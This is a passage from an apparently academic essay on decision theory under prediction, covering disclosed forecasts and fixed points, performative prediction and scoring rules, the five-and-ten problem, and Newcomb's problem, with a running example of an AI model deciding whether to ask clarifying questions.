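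Vavova tentatively suggests two ways to make this precise. The runner might be less than 70% confident that she will fail, even though the chance of failure is 70%. Vavova admits this would violate Lewis's principle that credence should match known chance. Or the runner might treat her record as weaker evidence than the lottery odds. Neither suggestion explains why she should expect to do better than before, since her past resolutions were also up to her and she kept 30% of them.

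Predicting failure can also affect which project a person should take on. In Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's 1986 example, an editor asks Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person for the job, and the best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. But if he accepts, he will put it off and never finish, which is worse than letting someone else do it. Jackson and Pargetter hold that he should decline. Their opponents say he should accept, since he is able to accept and then write the review.

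Suppose an invited reviewer values finishing the review at 10, declining at 6, and accepting without finishing at 0. If he has a 30% chance of finishing, accepting is worth 3, so he should decline. He should accept only if his chance of finishing is above 60%. If he can raise it to 80% by asking the editor to call every week, accepting is worth 8, so he should ask for the calls and accept.

Levi can allow this calculation because the professor will decide whether to write at a later time. Ramsey made a similar exception for the question "Shall I be able to keep it up?", though he thought that asking it meant "dissociating one's future self". But once the professor has accepted and is sitting at his desk, the same forecast gives him no reason not to write. If he treated the likelihood of not writing as a reason not to write, he would be using the reasoning that Joyce calls fallacious. The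 marathon is harder to classify because a resolution to train is a present choice about many later ones. The runner can use her record to plan for the mornings when she will want to stay in bed, but on each of those mornings she still has to decide whether to get up.

### Deferring to a forecast of one's own choice

In the running example, suppose the model will not choose whether to ask a clarifying question until next week's task arrives. Even on Levi's view, it can adopt the predictor's estimate of 0.30 today. The positions differ once the model is choosing.

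On Levi's view, the model should have no credence about its choice while it is still choosing, so it has none that deference could set to 0.30. Hájek objects that a person who learns an expert's probability for her choice should adopt it, which Levi's view forbids. Under that view, the model could keep its conditional credences, including Cr(A | P(A) = 0.30) = 0.30, but it could not condition on the report that P(A) = 0.30 when it arrived.

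It could not even have a credence about what an informative predictor will report. Suppose the predictor raises a flag in 80% of cases where the model will ask a question and in 20% of cases where it will not. If the model has a credence of 0.38 that the predictor will raise the flag, a formula that Rabinowicz gives determines its act credence:

Cr(A) = (0.38 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.30

Rabinowicz and Hájek can treat the forecast like any other expert opinion. But the model may have evidence the predictor lacks, because it may already be inclined to ask. If it has begun to draft a question, and 90% of the copies that got this far went on to ask one, it should adopt 0.90 as its probability of asking. This applies the earlier rule, which is to use the predictor's probability given everything the agent knows.

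If Joyce is right, the model may set the forecast aside while it chooses, and let its confidence follow its decision. Liu and Price go further and hold that an agent, while deliberating, is no longer asking what the evidence suggests it will do. Meanwhile, an engineer, or a separate program acting as the guest's phone, can keep using the 0.30 forecast.

On Vavova's view, the forecast is also useful during deliberation. If the model is resolving to ask a question on every ambiguous task, but the predictor forecasts that it will do so only 30% of the time, the model should take that as a sign that the resolution will be hard to keep. It could then put a reminder in its notes, just as the professor could ask for a weekly call.

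## What happens when the agent is told the prediction?

A model that is told it will ask a clarifying question only 30% of the time might put a reminder in its notes. If the reminder raises the rate to 66%, telling the model the prediction has made it inaccurate. To be accurate, a disclosed prediction, meaning one that the agent learns before it acts, has to account for how the agent responds to hearing it.

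Let f(p) be the probability that the agent does A once someone has told it that the probability is p. The announcement is accurate when

f(p) = p

A number that satisfies this equation is called a fixed point of f. Some agents have one fixed point, some have several, and some have none.

### Three agents

Suppose three models are each told the predicted probability that they will ask a question. The first tends to correct its course, asking more questions when the probability is low. The second is contrary and asks a question exactly when the probability is below 0.5. The third tends to conform to the prediction, perhaps because it treats the forecast as evidence of what its users expect.

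| Number announced | Correcting: 0.9 − 0.8p | Contrary | Conforming: 3p² − 2p³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 1 | 0.216 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.784 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |

For the correcting model, an announced probability p is accurate only if p = 0.9 − 0.8p, so the only accurate announcement is 0.5. No announcement is accurate for the contrary model. It always asks a question when the announced probability is below 0.5 and never asks one otherwise, so the announcement is always off by at least 0.5.

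For the conforming model, 3p² − 2p³ = p rearranges to p(2p − 1)(p − 1) = 0, which has the solutions 0, 0.5 and 1. A predictor that announces any of these will be right.

### When an accurate announcement exists

The contrary model is the only one of the three whose behaviour jumps. If f is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the number always makes only a small change in behaviour, it has at least one fixed point. On a graph of f, a fixed point is where the curve meets the diagonal, since f(p) = p there. The curve starts on or above the diagonal, because f(0) cannot be negative, and ends on or below it, because f(1) cannot exceed 1. Since the curve is unbroken, it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

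Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to forecasts over any finite number of outcomes. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, add that there is exactly one fixed point if a change in the announcement always changes behaviour by at most a fixed fraction, less than one, of that change. The correcting model meets this condition with a fraction of 0.8.

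An accurate announcement can exist but be impractical because a small error makes it badly wrong. Suppose we replace the contrary model's jump with a steep slope that falls from 1 at an announcement of 0.49 to 0 at 0.51. The function is now continuous and 0.50 is accurate, but if the predictor rounds up to 0.51, the true value is 0.

Economists argued about this problem long before machine learning. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces it to Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 thesis that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible because publishing them can make them false. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to prove that accurate public predictions can exist even when they influence the outcome, but they did not show how to find one efficiently.

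Perdomo gives a method for finding such predictions that does not require continuity, provided the predictor may randomise. For example, suppose the predictor tosses a fair coin and tells the contrary model 0.49 after heads and 0.51 after tails. The model asks a question after every 0.49 and never after a 0.51, so it asks half the time, and the average announcement is 0.50. Someone who checks the two forecasts together will find no error, but someone who checks them separately will find that both are badly wrong. Perdomo's guarantee likewise holds only for a chosen collection of tests.

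### Does a contrary agent refute complete prediction?

In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), the philosopher Michael Scriven argued that some choices are unpredictable in principle, even if nobody announces a prediction. In one of his examples, an insurance agent turns down a driver because of his record. The driver infers that the agent expects another accident, takes more care and has none.

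Scriven calls a person "contrapredictive" if proving the predictor wrong matters more to him than anything he could lose by choosing a different option. Suppose such a person knows all the predictor's information and has time to work out what follows from it. If the information implies that he will choose red wine, he will work this out and choose white. Scriven concludes that the information implies either a false prediction or none. Keeping the prediction secret doesn't help, because the person can reproduce it.

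Scriven considers the objection that statistical forecasts could still be correct. He replies that a person predicted to choose a certain way r% of the time can do so (100 − r)% of the time. But this response is the function f(p) = 1 − p, which has a fixed point at 50%, so a forecast of 50% would be correct. To defeat every statistical forecast, the person's behaviour must change discontinuously with the forecast, as the contrary model's does.

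David Lewis, who also formulated the Principal Principle, and Jane Shelby Richardson replied in 1966 with *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*. They accept that the predictor and the person avoiding prediction could each have perfect information, but deny that both could always have enough time to compute. Suppose each has to simulate everything the other does, and so needs one minute more than the other uses. Then no pair of times lets both finish. If the predictor has ten minutes and the avoider nine, only the predictor finishes, and the prediction comes true. If the times are reversed, the predictor has to guess.

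Scriven's argument needs such a pair of predictor and avoider, and Lewis and Richardson see no reason to think that one exists. Any given predictor may face some avoider who can out-compute it, and any given avoider may face some predictor who can out-compute it, but it does not follow that one avoider could escape all predictors. Imagining an avoider with unlimited computing does not help, because a predictor could be unlimited too, and then neither would ever stop computing.

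This reply works only against an avoider who has to reconstruct the prediction, because one who is told it needs no computation. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019), Ismael considers Pierre-Simon Laplace's imagined intelligence, which knows the position and momentum of every particle and can calculate the whole history of a deterministic universe. She asks what would happen if it had to reveal its prediction to a device built to do the opposite. Such a device could be as simple as a lamp that lights when it receives "off" and stays dark when it receives "on".

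Amanda Askell's *Does deliberation limit prediction?* imagines a machine that predicts people's behaviour with 99% accuracy when they have not seen its predictions. Bob, a rebel, takes an action if the machine gives it a probability below 50% and avoids it otherwise. Researchers ask the machine what Bob will do after he sees its answer. Askell identifies three assumptions that cannot all be true: some process predicts every process accurately, some process always does the opposite of the prediction it receives, and the second process can run with the first as a part of it.

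Other puzzles with this structure have different solutions. Computer scientists conclude from the halting problem that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Philosophers usually conclude from the grandfather paradox that a time traveller could not kill his grandfather while the grandfather was still a child. In Bob's case, Askell is willing to give up universal prediction, since it fails only where a prediction affects what it predicts.

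### What nobody can know and what nobody can announce

These cases limit what a predictor can truthfully tell the agent, not what it can know. An engineer who sees someone tell the contrary model "0.40" can correctly write "it will ask a question" on a sealed note. Laplace's intelligence could likewise know that it will send the lamp the message "off" and that the lamp will then light, but it cannot find a message that matches what the lamp does.

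If a prediction is sealed in a note, the agent can deliberately falsify it only by working out what the note contains. Scriven argues that the agent can always do this, so the limit on announced predictions applies to secret ones too. Lewis and Richardson's reply blocks this extension, because a predictor with enough extra computing time can reach a conclusion that the agent cannot work out.

An agent that predicts itself also learns the prediction. Askell suggests that Bob could himself be the prediction machine, in which case he learns each forecast as soon as he makes it. As long as his choice still responds to his own credence, no credence he could adopt would be accurate. However, Askell notes that if Bob cannot avoid forming an accurate prediction between deciding and acting, he will never manage to rebel against it.

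### Deferring to an announcement

In the running example, the outside predictor ran 1,000 copies of the model without showing them any forecast, so its estimate of 0.30 is for a model that hasn't seen one. A model of the correcting type that defers by adopting 0.30 will be wrong, because after hearing "0.30" it asks a question with probability 0.66.

The rule for evidence that the predictor lacks still applies, because the predictor's 0.30 does not account for the model having heard that number. The model should therefore use the predictor's probability given that fact, which is 0.66. However, if the model's behaviour responds to its own credence, and not only to the number it first heard, adopting 0.66 would lower its probability of asking to 0.37, and only a credence of 0.5 would stay accurate.

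The predictor can look for a number that the model won't need to correct. It can show one batch of copies the number 0.1, another batch 0.2, and so on, then check which number matches the fraction of copies that ask a question after seeing it. It would then announce 0.5, which the model could adopt unchanged. If the model is contrary, no number will match, and the predictor should either announce nothing or describe how the model responds to announcements, such as "you will ask if you hear a number below 0.5".

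The conforming model creates a different problem. It can defer to an announcement of 0, 0.5 or 1 and be right each time, so all three satisfy the deference formula. But the announcement determines whether the model never asks, asks half the time or always asks. A predictor that prefers a model that never asks can produce one by announcing 0, and the announcement will be accurate. The model's reasons for thinking the predictor is well informed do not show that it should let the predictor decide how often the model asks.

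### Performative prediction

Machine learning researchers study the same feedback as "performative prediction", a term from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020). Engineers often train a predictor on past data, deploy it, find that people's behaviour has changed, and train it again. Perdomo and colleagues call a predictor performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces. They give conditions under which repeated retraining converges to such a predictor.

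When the prediction is a single probability, retraining means announcing p, measuring f(p), and announcing that next. With the correcting model, starting at 0.30 gives 0.66, 0.37, 0.60, 0.42 and eventually 0.5. With the conforming model, the predictions move towards 0 if they start below 0.5 and towards 1 if they start above it. With f(p) = 1 − p, a predictor that starts at 0.3 alternates between 0.3 and 0.7 forever, although 0.5 would be accurate. If it moved only halfway to f(p) each time, it would reach 0.5 in one step. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, describes regularised retraining methods that similarly prevent large jumps between rounds.

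A stable prediction can still be a bad one. A predictor that announces 0.5 to the conforming model is exactly right, but its expected Brier score is 0.25. Every other number, including the inaccurate ones, would score better, and announcing 0 or 1 would earn a perfect score of 0. Perdomo proves more generally that a forecast can pass a very demanding set of accuracy tests, yet explain none of the variation in outcomes and have the greatest error of any available predictor. In an example from *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), methods that search for stable points converge to the worst one.

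### Scoring rules can reward inaccurate announcements

A scoring rule is proper if it rewards honest forecasts, as the Brier score does. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this incentive usually fails when the forecast affects the outcome.

Suppose a model responds slightly to what it hears, with f(p) = 0.24 + 0.2p. The only accurate announcement is 0.30, which has an expected Brier score of 0.21. If the forecaster instead announces 0.233, the model asks a question with probability 0.287, and the expected score is

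(0.233 − 0.287)² + 0.287 × 0.713 = 0.207

The forecaster can improve its score by announcing a number that is slightly too low. The lower number makes questions rarer, and rare events are easier to predict. The penalty for inaccuracy is the square of the error, so while the error is small, the gain is larger than the penalty.

If the model responds more strongly, with f(p) = 0.15 + 0.5p, the accurate announcement is still 0.30, but the forecaster does best by announcing 0. The model then asks 15% of the time, giving an expected score of 0.15. The correcting model is an exception because its fixed point is 0.5, where a slight change in the rate barely changes how predictable the outcome is. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such exceptions have probability zero when f is drawn from a suitably smooth random distribution and the fixed point is not at the edge of the range.

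The size of the error depends on how much influence the forecast has. For the Brier score and a yes-or-no event, setting the derivative of the expected score to zero gives

p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − ½)

where f′ is the slope of f. If the slope is never steeper than L, the best-scoring announcement is therefore off by at most L/2. When L is below 1, it is also within L / (2(1 − L)) of the fixed point. With L = 0.2, the first limit is 0.10 and the second is 0.125. In simulations with straight-line functions, the worst cases reached these limits for slopes up to 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random linear functions over five outcomes. The best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of five numbers.

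Their example of a newspaper that forecasts bank runs shows what else can go wrong. Readers who expect a run withdraw their money, so the probability of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The accurate forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The expected Brier score is 0.09 at both 0.1 and 0.9, so it gives the newspaper no reason to prefer 0.1, the forecast that probably saves the bank. Announcing that a run is certain scores better than either, because a run then happens with probability 0.946 and the expected score is 0.054. A forecaster rewarded for a low Brier score would therefore do best by announcing a certain run, which causes a probable run and overstates its probability.

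A different scoring rule can solve part of the problem. For yes-or-no events with a known L, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that bring the best announcement arbitrarily close to accurate. But the stakes under any such rule must vary enormously, so a forecaster might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents for accuracy near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every f with a given L. Using a model that includes audits of the forecaster, Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that proper rules can reward manipulation and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids this.

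Another solution is to keep the forecaster from gaining by influencing the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest holding f(p) fixed while choosing the next forecast, as retraining does. The forecaster then aims only to match the current probabilities, and the fixed point it reaches depends on its initial forecast.

### Forecasts that depend on the response

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proposes forecasting the outcome separately for each way people might respond. In its simplified example, a government orders social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid cases is above one half, and distancing always prevents them. No single forecast can be right, but the pair "many cases without distancing, few cases with it" is right whatever the government does, because the forecast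 affects the number of cases only through the government's decision.

Conditional forecasts create another opportunity to cheat, since nobody can check the forecast for a response that never happens. Suppose one treatment works half the time and another works a quarter of the time, and a doctor picks whichever has the better forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the doctor picks the first treatment and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster gives the first treatment only a 20% chance but forecasts the second honestly, the doctor picks the worse treatment and the expected score improves to about 0.19.

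Boeken and colleagues prove that standard scoring rules cannot prevent this in general, and they offer two alternatives. One pays the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out, plus a bonus for accuracy that is too small to affect which decision she wants. The other removes the reward for making outcomes easier to predict. If n people (or copies of a model) receive a forecast of p and a fraction r of them do A, the penalty is

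(r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1)

On average, this equals (f(p) − p)², the squared gap between the announcement and the behaviour it produced. The forecaster who gained by announcing 0.233 would now do best by announcing 0.30. But all three accurate bank-run forecasts would have an expected penalty of zero, so choosing between them would still require a criterion other than accuracy.

### Choosing among accurate beliefs

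In Abram Demski's proposal, *FixDT* (fixed-point decision theory), the agent starts with a function like f instead of settled credences. For every set of probabilities the agent might adopt, the function gives the probabilities the agent thinks would then be right. The agent has to settle on a fixed point, and if there are several, it should pick the one with the highest expected utility. Demski requires the function to be continuous so that a fixed point exists, and justifies this requirement as a limit on how precisely an agent knows itself.

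An agent of this kind might not need a separate procedure for choosing actions. Suppose an engineer connects a robot's motor to the robot's credence p that the motor will run, using the conforming function 3p² − 2p³. The robot can turn the motor on by becoming certain that it will run, and off by becoming certain that it won't. Either belief makes itself true, so the robot can adopt whichever has the better result.

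Demski doubts that an agent could learn which beliefs work this way. Suppose the robot gives equal weight to the correct function and to a false hypothesis, p/2, which halves every credence. The average of the two functions has only one fixed point, 0, so the robot becomes certain that the motor will stay off. It does, as both hypotheses predicted, so the robot gets no evidence against the false one and may never discover that it could have turned the motor on.

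Learning also depends on what happens near a fixed point. If the robot's credence is 0.9, the motor runs with probability 0.97, so experience pushes the credence towards 1. If its credence is 0.51, the motor runs with probability 0.515, so experience pushes the credence away from 0.5. Demski expects that agents could learn fixed points like 1 but not ones like 0.5, and nothing ensures that the learnable ones are good. He imagines a news network whose forecasts of bank runs always turn out about 5% too low, because each forecast causes a few more runs, so honest reporters keep raising their numbers. The network could order them to report 10% less than they believe, but viewers who noticed might add the 10% back.

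### The agent that proves it will take the worse option

An agent can also trap itself in a bad prediction by logic alone. In the five-and-ten problem, which Demski and Scott Garrabrant discuss in *Embedded Agency* (2019), an agent can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program and the rules of the situation. Before acting, it searches for a proof of the following statement:

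P: If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0.

The agent takes the $5 if it finds a proof of P, and otherwise takes the $10. This is less safe than it looks. P seems plainly false, but in formal logic "if X, then Y" counts as true whenever X is false, so the second half of P is true of any agent that does not take the $10.

The trap depends on Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. If one can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then one can prove P. The argument runs as follows:

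1. Suppose a proof of P exists. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. The agent then gets $5, so the first half of P is true. It does not take the $10, so the second half is true as well.
3. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the agent can prove this by reasoning about its own program.
4. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

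The agent has made no logical mistake, and everything it proved is true. It never finds out that the $10 was worth more, because it never takes the $10. In a discussion of Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), Demski compares this with a person who knows he will take the $10 and has absurd ideas about what would happen otherwise, such as that he would have to be blind to take the $5. These ideas do him no harm because they are about the worse option, whereas the agent takes the $5 because its absurd ideas are about the $10.

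Adding uncertainty does not necessarily help. An agent that is 95% certain it faces the five-and-ten problem can still reason the same way about that case. Garrabrant points out that an agent that actually takes the $10 now and then would learn what it is worth, but an agent that keeps experimenting will sometimes try things it cannot undo, such as shutting itself off.

Another remedy is the "chicken rule": whenever the agent proves that it will take one option, it takes the other. If its proof system is sound, the agent can then never prove which option it will take, so it cannot rule out either one. According to Garrabrant, such an agent will eventually prove that the $5 is worth $5 and the $10 is worth $10. He warns that the rule can fail if the agent's search for proofs has gaps. An agent might miss the proof of "I take the $5", find a proof of "I take the $5 and 1 + 1 = 2", and make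 the same mistake as before.

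## Does being predicted make the agent's own choice evidence?

A prediction can matter to an agent even if the agent never learns what it was. In Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, a predictor forecasts the agent's choice and acts on that forecast before the agent chooses. The choice is therefore evidence of what the predictor did. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent should take this evidence into account.

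### Newcomb's problem

Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, describes a version of Newcomb's problem with the usual sums of money. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player can take the opaque box alone or take both. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that she would take both. The predictor is right about 99% of the time.

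| | If she takes only the opaque box | If she takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box full | wins $1,000,000, with probability 0.99 | wins $1,001,000, with probability 0.01 |
| Opaque box empty | wins nothing, with probability 0.01 | wins $1,000, with probability 0.99 |

Under evidential decision theory, the value of an act is its average payoff, weighted by the agent's credences conditional on that act:

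V(one box) = 0.01 × $0 + 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

An evidentialist therefore takes one box, and would do so even if the predictor were much less accurate. Taking one box has the higher evidential value whenever it raises the probability of a full box by more than 0.001, so it is enough for the predictor to be right 50.1% of the time about either choice.

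Under causal decision theory, only what the act would bring about counts. The predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, and the player cannot change that now. Let q be her credence that the box is full. Since her choice has no effect on the contents, q is the same in both calculations:

U(one box) = $1,000,000 × q

U(both boxes) = $1,000,000 × q + $1,000

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is.

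Evidentialists ask causalists why they aren't rich if they are so clever. Lewis, a causalist, answered that the riches in the game are reserved for irrational people. *The Absurdity of Rational Choice* (Bourne and Caddick Bourne, 2024) points out that a causalist can also ask the evidentialist why she isn't richer, since she left $1,000 behind. Lewis thought the debate was "hopelessly deadlocked".

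### A friend who can see into the box

Causalists often imagine that the player has a friend who can see inside the opaque box. If he sees a million dollars, he will want her to take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000. If he sees that it's empty, he will want her to take both and get $1,000 rather than nothing. She doesn't know what he sees, but she knows what he would advise. He is better informed than she is and wants the best for her, so it seems she should take his advice without waiting to hear it.

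Gallow's *Decision and Foreknowledge* (2022) uses a friend like this in a simpler game. A player chooses between a left box and a right box. Each box contains $100 if the predictor expected her to go left and $10 if it expected her to go right. She is certain that the prediction is correct. An evidentialist values the left box at $100 and the right one at $10, so she would pay up to $90 to take the left one instead of the right. A friend who can see $100 in each box would think she was wasting her money. According to Gallow, the player controls what she has reason to believe about the boxes and mistakes this for control over what is in them.

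An evidentialist can answer that the friend's advice suits someone who has seen inside the opaque box. If he told the player that the box was full, her choice would no longer be evidence about its contents, and she would take both boxes too. Until he tells her, she has to average over what he might be seeing, and if she takes both boxes, the opaque one is probably empty. In the simpler game, a player who pays $80 for the left box leaves with $20, while one who takes the right box for free leaves with $10.

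The two sides therefore agree about deferring to the friend once he reports what he sees. They disagree about whether the player should act on advice she can foresee when she lacks the evidence behind it. The earlier theorem about letting a trusted predictor choose does not settle this, because it assumes that the agent's credences about the world are the same whichever option she considers.

### When the agent can read the same record

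Whether a choice is evidence depends on how the predictor works and what the player already knows. Suppose the predictor looks only at past choices. Half of all players have a record of taking one box, the other half have a record of taking both, and everyone repeats her habit 99% of the time. The predictor fills the opaque box for players with a one-box record:

| | Takes one box today | Takes both today |
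|---|---|---|
| One-box record, so box full | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| Two-box record, so box empty | 0.005 | 0.495 |

This predictor is right 99% of the time. For a player who doesn't know what her record shows, the probability that the box is full is 0.495 / 0.50 = 0.99 if she takes one box and 0.01 if she takes both. The evidential values are $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, as before.

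Now suppose she reads her record and finds that she has always taken one box. She knows that the opaque box is full. If she takes both boxes today, she will be one of the few people who break their habit, and the box will still be full:

Cr(full | one-box record and takes one) = Cr(full | one-box record and takes both) = 1

On both evidential and causal decision theory, taking one box is now worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,001,000. If her record shows that she has always taken both, taking one is worth $0 and taking both is worth $1,000. Evidentialists and causalists both take two boxes, because the record screens off her choice from the contents of the box. This holds even if the record doesn't settle what is in the box. If the predictor reads the record and then fills the box with probability 0.9, taking one box is worth $900,000 and taking both is worth $901,000.

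Ellery Eells used this kind of screening to defend evidential decision theory in the early 1980s. Critics had described a case in which a gene causes both smoking and cancer. If smoking is evidence of the gene, an evidentialist who enjoys smoking apparently has to give it up, even though abstaining cannot change her genes. Eells argued that the gene can influence a rational person's choice only through her beliefs and desires. If she knows what these are, she learns nothing more about the gene from her choice. Price calls arguments of this type the Tickle Defence, because in the simplest version the smoker notices an urge, or "tickle", that gives her the same evidence about the gene as her choice would. Similarly, if a predictor uses only a player's past choices, a player who knows that record learns nothing more about the prediction from her present choice.

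The screen fails if the player's knowledge of her record is even slightly uncertain. Suppose she is 99.9% confident that she has a one-box record. If she takes both boxes, she has either broken a strong habit or misremembered, and the second explanation gains ground. Her credence that the box is full falls to

(0.999 × 0.01) / (0.999 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 0.99) = 0.91

Taking both boxes is then worth about $911,000 to an evidentialist, while taking one is worth almost $1,000,000. Eells's defence has the same weakness when someone does not fully know her own desires. Lewis accepted that the defence works for fully rational agents, if rationality includes self-knowledge, but he wanted a decision theory that could also advise everyone else. Paul Horwich answered that an act can be correct relative to a person's beliefs even if those beliefs are irrational.

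The player's record also fails to screen off her choice from the prediction if the predictor uses information she cannot see, such as a brain scan or the behaviour of a copy. Suppose such a predictor is right 99% of the time about players with one-box records, including those about to two-box. A player who has read her one-box record then again expects $990,000 from one-boxing and $11,000 from two-boxing.

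Repeated play changes the causal calculation too. If the predictor adds today's choice to the record it will consult tomorrow, taking one box today may cause it to fill tomorrow's box, and a causalist may think that is worth giving up today's $1,000.

### Newcomb's problem as inadmissible evidence

Price argues that Newcomb problems involve a special case of what Lewis called inadmissible evidence, which bears on an outcome other than through the outcome's chance. In Newcomb problems, the evidence is conditional on what the agent does. Price replaces the predictor with a coin to show the connection.

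Someone offers the player a free bet on a fair coin. A bet on heads pays $100 if it wins, and a bet on tails pays $50. Going by the chances, heads is worth $50 and tails $25. Then a source with a crystal ball truthfully tells her that when she bets, the coin lands tails about 99% of the time. With this information, heads is worth about $1 and tails about $49.50. Lewis held that a person with inadmissible evidence should follow it rather than the known chance, so his view implies that she should bet on tails.

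Price then lets the player decline to bet. The crystal ball now supports only a conditional credence, of 0.99 in tails if she bets. She cannot use this credence in Lewis's version of causal decision theory, where an agent weights each hypothesis about how outcomes depend on her acts by her unconditional credence in it, so that the evidence an act would provide has no influence. According to Price, the only unconditional credence available is 0.5, so the theory favours betting on heads.

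Lewis then has three options. If he advises heads in both games, he contradicts his view of inadmissible evidence. If he advises tails in both, he contradicts his decision theory. If he advises tails in the first game and heads in the second, his advice changes because the second game lets the player refuse free money, which no sensible player would do.

This conflict depends on whether the player can have a credence about her own choice. If her credence that she will bet is b, her unconditional credence in tails is 0.5 + 0.49b. Tails is the better bet when this credence exceeds two thirds, or when b is above 0.34. The bet is free, so b should be close to 1, and a causalist can advise tails in both games. Price cannot accept this answer because he agrees with Levi that a deliberating agent has no credence about her own choice.

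In a third game, the coin determines whether an opaque box will contain a million dollars. The crystal ball shows that the coin lands tails for 99% of people who take one box and heads for 99% of people who take both. If tails means the box is full, the payoffs and probabilities are the same as in Newcomb's problem.

Hall's proposal lets chance take account of all the agent's evidence, and Price's remedy extends this proposal to causation. On this account, an outcome depends causally on an act if an expert advising the agent would treat the act as changing the outcome's probability. The contents of the opaque box then depend causally on the player's choice, even though the predictor acted first, so causal and evidential decision theory both favour taking one box. Someone who prefers the ordinary notion of causation can keep it, but should then make an exception to causal decision theory,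 as Lewis made an exception to the Principal Principle. Price thinks taking one box is rational either way.

On this view, people still cannot change their genes by giving up cigarettes. Price distinguishes the smoking case from Newcomb's problem by asking what would happen if a random device assigned the acts. People whom the device told not to smoke would be as likely as anyone else to have the gene, so for someone deciding whether to smoke, abstaining is no evidence about the gene. A predictor that could foresee even random assignments would still be right about the players, so a player facing it should take one box. Price concedes that no realistic predictor could do this.

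The predictor that relies on past choices would also fail Price's standard, since a random choice would match the record only half the time. By that standard, the player should therefore take both boxes even before she reads her record, although the ordinary evidential calculation favours taking one. Price argues that an agent who is deciding cannot regard her act as correlated with anything she could learn beforehand, because she could learn it and then do the opposite.

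Price compares causalists to someone who keeps betting on heads because the coin is fair, loses nearly every time, and calls the winners irrational. Causalists can reply that a player who wins on tails would have won nothing by betting on heads, whereas a player who wins a million dollars with one box would have had $1,000 more with both. Price recognises this difference but denies that the one-boxer would have had more, because on his account taking both boxes would have made the opaque box empty. Bourne and Caddick Bourne reply that taking both boxes remains a coherent policy even with news from the future. They think each side's choice looks absurd to the other, and that this is a real drawback but does not make either choice irrational.

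### News from the future

Lewis excluded agents with foreknowledge of chance events from his decision theory, saying that they were "much more problematic" than Newcomb's problem. He explained why in a 1982 letter published in Rabinowicz's *Letters from Long Ago* (2009). In his example, a soldier can spend all his money on armour that would greatly increase his chance of surviving a battle. The soldier has trustworthy news from the future that he will survive, but he doesn't know from it whether he will have bought the armour. Lewis wrote that he had no idea whether buying it was rational.

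Rabinowicz assigns survival a value of 100 and poverty a value of −10, and sets the chance of survival at 2/3 with armour and 1/3 without. If the soldier treats his survival as settled, buying is worth 90 and not buying is worth 100. If he uses the chances and ignores the news, buying is worth 56.7 and not buying is worth 33.3. The first calculation leaves out the possibility that he will survive because of the armour, while the second omits reliable information.

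Rabinowicz proposes to calculate with "centered chances", which take account of what happens after the choice as well as before it. For an act the agent performs, the centered chance of an outcome given that act is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it does not. For an act he does not perform, it is the ordinary chance of the outcome given the act and everything that happens regardless of the act. Suppose he declines a bet on a fair coin, but someone tosses it anyway and it lands heads. The centered chance of heads given that he bets is then 1. If instead nobody tosses the coin because he declined, that chance is 1/2.

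Let c be the soldier's credence that he will buy the armour. If he does buy it, he survives, so buying is worth 90, while going without would have been worth 33.3. If he does not buy it, he survives anyway, so going without is worth 100, while buying would have been worth 56.7. Averaging over the two possibilities gives

U(buy) = 90c + 56.7(1 − c)

U(do not buy) = 33.3c + 100(1 − c)

Buying is better when c is above 13/30, or about 0.43. Learning that the soldier will survive also raises c, because survival is more likely with armour. If he was 30% confident that he would buy it, he should become 46% confident, which is just above the threshold.

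On this account, act credences matter, because the right choice depends on how likely the agent thinks he is to make it. Rabinowicz finds this strange. He adds that if decision theory must always ignore such credences, Lewis was right to say that it does not apply to these cases. Rabinowicz also suggests defining a centered chance as the value that the ordinary chance approaches over time, but this definition has a technical problem. In an endless series of fair tosses that all land tails, the chance of getting heads at least once stays at 1 forever, although the centered chance should be 0. He admits he has no answer to this.

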